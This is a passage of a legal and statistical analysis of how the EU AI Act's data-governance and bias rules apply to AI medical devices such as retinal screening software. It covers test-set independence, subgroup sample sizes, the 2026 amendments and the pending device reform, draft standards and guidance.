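A clinical study with newly recruited patients will usually be independent enough for the AI Act's final test, but the manufacturer can easily lose that independence afterwards by using the study data to choose between versions of the software. If the developers try ten versions on the same 200 diseased eyes, each with a true sensitivity of 85% and unrelated errors, the best one will score nearly 89% on average through luck alone. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

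The duty to correct bias can cause the same problem. If the study of 2,000 patients shows that the software misses more disease in one ethnic group, the manufacturer has to respond, perhaps by retraining the model. It then needs new patients to test the new version. It is therefore better to look for differences between groups in the validation data before running the final study. The manufacturer can still check in advance who is in the testing set, because that does not require running the software.

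#### Stored images and "clinical data"

The manufacturer might run the finished software on 5,000 archived photographs instead of recruiting patients. The photographs can be suitable testing data under the AI Act, but it is less clear whether the results are "clinical data" under Article 2(48) of the MDR.

The definition accepts four sources, and the most likely one here is a clinical investigation of the device itself, which the MDR defines as a systematic investigation "involving one or more human subjects". Lawyers could argue either way about whether a study of old photographs involves human subjects. If it does not, an unpublished in-house study has no obvious place in the definition, because it does not concern an equivalent device, has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and is not part of post-market surveillance.

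A notified body is unlikely to reject the study for this reason alone, because MDCG's 2020 guidance on evaluating software accepts retrospective analysis as evidence of clinical performance. The manufacturer would still be wise to run it like a clinical study, with a written protocol and a fixed version of the software, and to consider publishing it.

The IVDR causes less difficulty for the maker of the pathology software. It defines a performance study as one that aims to establish or confirm how a device performs. The definition does not require human subjects, so it covers running the software on archived slides.

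The MDR's definition of clinical data may soon widen. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023) would reform both device regulations. Under Recital 9, clinical data would include published studies of the device itself, even without peer review. A retrospective study might therefore qualify if the manufacturer posted it online, but apparently not if it remained unpublished. The proposal would also let more manufacturers demonstrate safety and performance with non-clinical data alone.

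#### Clinical benefit

Article 10 sets no requirement about clinical benefit. This makes little difference for the retinal software, because MDCG accepts that accurate diagnostic information can itself be the benefit. But the insulin pump's manufacturer has to show an effect on patients, which no set of testing data can demonstrate.

For diagnostic software, one well-designed study can serve as the AI Act's final test and provide much of the MDR's evidence of clinical performance. The less directly the device's benefit depends on the accuracy of its output, the less well a single study serves both purposes.

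### Passing one law and failing the other

A device can satisfy Article 10 and still fail its clinical evaluation. Suppose the maker of the retinal software has representative photographs, careful grading, complete records and a thorough examination for bias, but the final test shows a sensitivity of 70% when the clinical evaluation plan required at least 85%. The manufacturer has still complied with Article 10, and its data were good enough to reveal the shortfall. The software might also breach the AI Act's separate rules on accuracy.

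A competitor might train its software on an archive of photographs from a data broker that kept no record of which clinics took them or who graded them. If the competitor then ran an excellent study in 2,000 new patients and the software found 93% of the cases, its clinical evaluation could succeed, because that evaluation concerns the finished device. The competitor would still fail Article 10, because it could not document the origin and labelling of its training data or properly examine the data for bias.

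A good result in real patients is better evidence of safety than a description of the training data, so the competitor could reasonably object that patients gain nothing from the missing records if the software works. This is the best argument for relying on the device regulations alone. But a study of 2,000 patients may include only a handful of people with retinopathy from a small minority, so it could miss a serious failure in that group. Records of the training data might have shown that the group was absent, and the manufacturer could then have checked how the software performs in that group. The records also matter when the manufacturer retrains the software, because the old study does not cover the new version.

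### Whether the device regulations already give equal protection

The July 2026 amendments turned this argument into a legal test. Under the new Article 2(13), reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Commission may limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act for products such as medical devices, on two conditions. The product law must give equivalent or higher protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", and the limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall protection. According to Recital 5 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the purpose is to make compliance easier and reduce duplication.

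The Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that supplement a law, by 2 August 2027. These acts must specify which systems and requirements are affected and under what conditions. The deadline is one year before Article 10 starts to apply to devices, so manufacturers will have limited time to adjust.

Read literally, the "or" in the first condition would let a device rule qualify by protecting health equally well, even if it did nothing about discrimination. The second condition should exclude such a rule, because dropping the Act's protection against discrimination would reduce the overall level of protection.

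MDCG 2025-6 can be used to support either side of the argument over whether the device regulations are equivalent to Article 10. It states that the regulations do not explicitly address AI-specific risks, which suggests that they are not equivalent, but it also claims that Annex II already requires representative training data, which suggests that they partly are. The case for equivalence is most convincing for testing data, where a clinical evaluation requires similar evidence and often more. It is much weaker for records of training data, and weakest for the search for unlawful discrimination, which has no clear counterpart in the MDR or IVDR. A delegated act that limited only the overlapping duties on testing data would be easier to defend than one that set aside Article 10 as a whole.

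### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The proposal COM(2025) 1023 would go much further than Article 2(13). It would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's two lists of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft.

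Article 10 does not apply to Section B products, so the manufacturer of the retinal software would no longer have to comply with it directly, although the software would still count as high-risk. Article 4a does not apply to those products either. Unless the legislature added it, the manufacturer would lose the AI Act's legal basis for using ethnicity data to correct bias, along with the duty to look for bias. The delegated acts under Article 2(13) would also become irrelevant to devices, because that provision concerns only Section A.

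Parts of Article 10 could be reintroduced through the device regulations. For existing Section B laws, the AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI under those laws. But the Commission would first have to adopt such rules, and they could differ from Article 10. The summary of amendments in the European Commission's proposal lists the addition of cybersecurity to the general safety requirements for devices, but no equivalent addition for data governance or bias. The proposal's full title, as given by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), limits the change to the AI Act to the list of laws in Annex I.

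The proposal would also reduce scrutiny of devices under the MDR. It would lower the risk class of some software and reduce notified bodies' reviews of technical documentation for classes IIa and IIb. Software that dropped to class I and no longer needed a notified body would stop being high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission estimates that the measures it could quantify would save more than €3 billion a year, and it decided that a formal impact assessment was neither necessary nor appropriate.

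### The positions of industry, testing bodies and legislators

Parliament had already tried to make this change during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus. On 26 March 2026 it adopted an amendment that would have moved every law in Section A, including the MDR and IVDR, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep the requirements of both laws in parallel. The final text left the device regulations in Section A and added Article 2(13). Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary.

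MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, had supported Parliament's version. It argues that full integration into the device regulations would have given manufacturers "a single, streamlined compliance pathway". Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, published in April 2026, maintained that Parliament had not deleted or weakened the high-risk requirements for devices. That is hard to reconcile with Parliament's press release on the same position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which reported MEPs' view that obligations "can be less stringent" for products already under sectoral laws. MedTech Europe's point about duplication is sound where the two laws require the same test, but its claim that nothing would be lost could be true only if the device regulations adopted the content of Article 10.

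The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection organisations, opposes the move. In September 2026, its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned that legislators might take medical devices out of the AI Act almost unnoticed, as a side effect of the device reform. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from the checks it defends, while MedTech Europe's members would save money without them. Still, its concern fits the proposal, which would both remove the direct duty to examine training data and reduce independent reviews of the devices.

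In *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026), the International Diabetes Federation, which represents people the retinal software would screen, called for patient safety to remain at the core of the reform.

The law firm Taylor Wessing expected the device reform to become the main forum for settling the overlap, and it has. Parliament's public health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026. The committee's changes largely retain the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its criticism suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B, at least in some form.

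The Council may be harder to persuade. Its members were still examining the reform in July 2026, according to the IDF, and months earlier the Council had insisted on keeping devices under both laws. The committee's vote does not change the law, so until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, devices remain in Section A and their manufacturers have to prepare for Article 10.

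## When a dataset is sufficiently representative

A manufacturer preparing for Article 10 must decide when its data are "sufficiently representative", but neither the AI Act nor MDCG explains how to measure this. *Radiology AI Faces EU AI Act Compliance Hurdles*, a November 2025 article on medical imaging, describes the lack of standard quantitative methods as a grey area that could lead to underdiagnosis in some groups.

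### Three meanings of "representative"

A dataset can mirror the patient population, so that a group making up 5% of patients also makes up 5% of the data. It can cover every relevant subgroup, whatever the proportions. Or it can hold enough cases from each subgroup to measure how well the device performs in that subgroup.

A dataset that does one of these things may not do the others. For example, a random sample of 2,000 patients mirrors the population but has a 37% chance of including nobody with an eye condition that affects one patient in 2,000.

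Measuring performance in a small group is harder still. Suppose the maker of the retinal software tests it on one photograph from each of 2,000 patients, sampled in proportion to the population. Disease is visible in 10% of the photographs, and an ethnic minority makes up 5% of the patients. The software finds 180 of the 200 diseased eyes, a sensitivity of 90%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 85% to 93%.

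The minority contributes 100 photographs, of which about 10 show disease. If the software finds nine of those, its sensitivity is again 90%, but the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The software may work very well for this group, or it may miss more than a third of the cases.

To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, the manufacturer needs this many diseased cases (using the normal approximation):

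n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

At 10% prevalence, finding 139 diseased cases requires 1,390 patients from the minority. If the manufacturer samples in proportion to the population, it needs 27,800 patients in total. It could instead recruit extra patients from the minority alone.

| Test set | Patients | Minority patients | Diseased minority cases | Mirrors the population | Measures the minority to within 5 points |
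|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 10 | Yes | No |
| Large proportional | 27,800 | 1,390 (5%) | 139 | Yes | Yes |
| Enriched | 3,290 | 1,390 (42%) | 139 | No | Yes |

The enriched set is much cheaper, but the manufacturer has to weight the results to match the real patient population. If sensitivity is 92% in the majority group and 72% in the minority group, the unweighted average in the enriched set is about 84%, while sensitivity in the real patient population is 91%.

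Even 139 cases are only enough to estimate sensitivity in one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with sensitivities of 90% and 80%, the manufacturer needs about 200 diseased cases in each.

The legal texts require more than mirroring the target population. Article 10(3) also requires appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned. MDCG calls for "a sample of adequate size" and data that help to identify subgroups in which the model may underperform. Ten diseased cases are too few to identify such subgroups. For testing data, having enough cases per subgroup should therefore matter more than matching exact proportions. For training data, coverage probably matters more than either, because a model cannot learn from patients who are not in the data.

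Neither text gives a margin of error, though, and the choice greatly affects how many cases are needed. With a margin of 10 percentage points instead of 5, about 35 diseased cases would be enough.

### Performance gaps in CE-marked eye software

The largest independent comparison of retinal software shows how much data precise subgroup results can require. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compares eight systems' results on photographs from 202,886 screening appointments in North East London with the final human grades. The researchers invited the makers of 25 systems that had or might have a CE marking in class IIa, and eight took part. None of the companies had used these photographs in development.

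The researchers had calculated in advance that they needed 200,000 appointments. They wanted similarly precise results for White, Black and South Asian patients in detecting proliferative retinopathy, the most serious form, which was present at only about 1% of appointments.

Overall sensitivity for disease that required a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The figures for four of the systems, leaving out photographs that the human graders could not read, show how differently the gaps can fall:

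| Sensitivity for referable disease | White | Black | Aged 30–44 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 85.9% | 88.9% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 88.5% | 76.2% |

DRISTi and Retmarker were each about 7 percentage points less sensitive in Black patients than in White patients. MONA had almost no such gap but did much worse in older people. EyeArt's sensitivity was high in every group, but among patients without referable disease, it wrongly flagged 48% of Black patients and 36% of White patients.

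Rudnicka and colleagues nevertheless concluded that performance was equitable, because each system's sensitivity for moderate to proliferative retinopathy typically varied by less than 2 points between groups. Most of the overall variation came from mild retinopathy with signs of disease at the centre of the retina. This reasoning is reasonable for software that sorts patients for human grading, where the most urgent cases matter most. A manufacturer that claims its software detects all referable disease could not use this reasoning to dismiss a 7-point gap.

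The study probably understates the problem across the market, because manufacturers that expected poor results may have declined to take part. Despite the study's size, some uncertainty remained for patients under 30, for whom DRISTi's sensitivity was 79%, with an interval from about 76% to 83%.

### What manufacturers disclose

Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons from published data. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 AI products for analysing eye images, 35 of them approved in the EU. It found 131 clinical evaluation studies, which described 192 datasets. The studies reported patients' ages for 52% of the datasets, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. Seven products had no peer-reviewed evidence of performance.

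Only 29 of the 131 studies included a sample-size calculation, and five of those used a smaller sample than the calculation required. These figures mean that a hospital often cannot tell from the published evidence whether a product's test patients resembled its own. They do not prove that the devices would fail Article 10, because manufacturers may have given notified bodies fuller information.

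### Does a representative test set show that the device works?

Good performance on a representative test set shows that software will work for its patients only if several assumptions hold, each of which is open to challenge. The assumptions are that the manufacturer can name the population, that the traits it recorded are the ones that affect performance, that every group is large enough, and that cameras and patients stay the same.

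An intended purpose such as "adults with diabetes" covers millions of people, and nobody has a complete list of them. Some countries, including France, do not collect ethnicity in their census, so a manufacturer may not know what proportions to aim for. It can still describe a narrower population well, such as the people invited to a screening programme. Such programmes record the ages of the people they invite and how much disease they find, and the London programme also records ethnicity. The manufacturer can use these people as its reference population, as long as it does not claim that the result holds everywhere.

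Recorded traits may be poor stand-ins for what causes the software's errors. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score* (2025) notes that researchers often use ethnicity as a substitute for biological variability, and offers a direct measure of pigmentation in the photograph instead. Age is probably also a stand-in in the London study, where the age gaps likely reflect cataracts and small pupils. But an imperfect stand-in can still reveal a problem, as age did there. Ethnicity may also reflect differences that a pigment score would miss, such as later diagnosis or worse access to care. A careful manufacturer would use both recorded traits and direct measurements where it lawfully can.

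The objection about small groups is the hardest to answer because there are too many to measure each one precisely. If a quarter of the minority in the earlier example is over 75, measuring sensitivity in that quarter as precisely as in the whole minority takes four times as many minority patients. Statistical models can use data from larger groups, but this requires assuming that the groups are similar, which is what the manufacturer is trying to find out. The manufacturer can focus on groups with a known reason for concern, such as older patients with cataracts, and report wide intervals for the rest. This is a defensible use of limited data, but it leaves uncertainty about the smallest groups.

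Finally, a dataset can become less representative as clinics buy new cameras and populations change. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, several products performed differently on different cameras. US approvals for three of the products name the cameras that clinics may use, but the review found no such restriction in the EU. A manufacturer can restrict the cameras voluntarily and monitor results after launch. The test result then supports a claim about a particular version of the software on particular cameras, which is narrower but much easier to defend than a claim that the software works for its patients.

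### An EU-wide or a local population

The CE marking allows sales throughout the EU, but Article 10(4) concerns the specific setting where the system will be used. *Radiology AI Faces EU AI Act Compliance Hurdles* gives the example of software for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays at a busy public hospital in Berlin. Its data would need to reflect the city's immigrant communities, social differences and air pollution, as well as how heavily patients smoke.

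That works for software built for one hospital, but few manufacturers could do it for every hospital in the EU. An EU-wide average is not enough either, because good results in nine countries can hide a failure in the tenth. The most workable approach is to include sites that differ in ways likely to affect the software, and to report each site's results separately. If sensitivity is similar in a Finnish hospital and a Greek pharmacy, the manufacturer has some reason to expect it to hold in Poland. If it varies widely, the manufacturer needs local data or a narrower intended purpose.

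Data from outside the EU raise a similar problem. Under MDCG's 2020 guidance, manufacturers can use such data if they justify why the data apply, and the industry relies on them heavily. The datasets in the scoping review most often came from the United States (39), China (27), the UK and India (15 each), and France and Singapore (13 each), and of these countries only France is in the EU.

The London data show that foreign data can be useful even when they do not mirror an EU population. About 39% of the appointments were for South Asian patients, a much higher share than in most EU screening programmes. But over 34,000 were for Black patients, which makes the data very useful for measuring performance in that group. The clinics used drops to widen patients' pupils, however, so the results are of little use for judging performance in pharmacies that photograph undilated eyes.

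### Skewed training data, copies and synthetic images

A manufacturer with skewed training data but good test results might argue that the data were sufficiently representative because the software learned what it needed. This argument has some force, since "sufficiently" implies a purpose, and the obvious purpose is performance in patients. The London researchers could also judge eight systems without examining their training data.

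Article 10(3) applies to training data as well as testing data, and it makes no exception for devices that test well. Test results are also weak evidence when they rest on few cases. Detecting nine of 10 cases in a minority group cannot show that the training data served that group well, whereas detecting 180 of 200 would be fairly strong evidence. The best reading is that good subgroup results can help to justify imperfect proportions in the training data, but cannot replace a description of who is in the data.

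Manufacturers can try to correct a skewed dataset by oversampling, which means giving a rare group a larger share of the data than it has in the population. Recruiting more patients from that group adds information, while copying existing photographs can only increase their influence on the model during training.

Duplicating cases in a test set makes the results look more precise than they are. If the manufacturer copies the minority's 10 diseased cases until it has 140, and the software still finds 90% of them, the calculated confidence interval narrows from 60–98% to 84–94%, even though the photographs still come from only 10 people.

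Synthetic images, which another AI model generates, have a similar limit. They can add variety to training data, for example by imitating a dim camera. But a generator trained on images of only 10 diseased eyes from a minority group has little basis for generating more. In a final test, synthetic images would mainly show how the software handles the generator's output. The Act does not ban them from testing data, but the evidence for any claim about performance in a subgroup should come from real patients.

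### Models whose training data the manufacturer cannot see

Some manufacturers now start from a general-purpose model, which another company has trained on broad data for many tasks, and adapt it with their own medical images. The maker of the retinal software might know its own 15,000 photographs in detail but have almost no information about the millions of images that the original developer used.

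It is unclear whether Article 10 covers those original images. The Act's definition of training data, read literally, includes them because they shaped parameters that remain in the finished product. But the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and only their developers can control the original data. The literal reading could keep many of these models out of medical devices, while a narrower reading that excludes the original images would let a manufacturer avoid questions about most of its data by buying a model instead of training one.

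The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. They must also give documentation to companies that build on their models, with an exception for some open-source models. A summary is unlikely to show, for example, how many retinal photographs came from people over 80. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, the manufacturer's safest course is to obtain whatever documentation it can, apply Article 10 fully to its own data and test subgroups more thoroughly than it otherwise would.

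It should also avoid testing on public datasets, since the original developer may have trained on them. This would change current practice, as 45% of the datasets in the scoping review came from existing public collections, epidemiological studies or earlier trials.

### Draft standards and Commission guidelines

Two European standards may eventually answer some of these questions. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are drafting them as harmonised standards, which give a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites them in the Official Journal. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, describes both:

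- prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of datasets, and defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.
- prEN 18283 covers the assessment and treatment of bias in data and in models.

In February 2026 the drafters aimed to send both standards to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The German standards body, DIN, has since issued the bias standard as a draft dated November 2026, according to its *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). In August 2026 the project page for the other standard, DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, still listed no published draft.

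Neither document gives a presumption of conformity yet, and a draft can fail its enquiry vote. ETUC reported that prEN 18286, a related draft on quality management, failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC still published it later in 2026, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, so a failed first vote does not necessarily delay a standard by years.

The scope of prEN 18283 could leave out biases that Article 10 covers. According to DIN, it includes bias that a system's provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specifications. Article 10 addresses biases that are likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the company objects to them. If the maker of the retinal software specified only an overall sensitivity of 85%, much lower sensitivity in one ethnic group might meet its specification but would still fall under Article 10.

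The European Commission has not yet published its guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, which MDCG is waiting for. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the original deadline. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft covers only which systems are high-risk.

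### Voluntary recommendations

In the meantime, manufacturers can use two sets of international recommendations, neither binding in the EU. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Under these principles, datasets should represent the intended patients, and test data should be independent of the training data. MDCG's wording about "a sample of adequate size" closely follows these principles, so manufacturers already following them will find much of MDCG 2025-6 familiar.

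STANDING Together, an international project on diversity in health data, published 29 more detailed recommendations in December 2024, some for people who compile datasets and others for people who use them to develop or test AI. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* recommends that future validation studies follow them.

The IMDRF principles set the goal, while STANDING Together is more useful for the records that Article 10(2) requires. To follow the IMDRF principles, the manufacturer of the retinal software would aim to include enough patients over 80. STanding Together would also have it record that its archive has few of them, explain how the clinics categorised ethnicity, and report results for the groups most at risk of harm. Neither document sets a minimum number of cases per group, so the manufacturer still has to choose a margin of error and defend it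 to the notified body.
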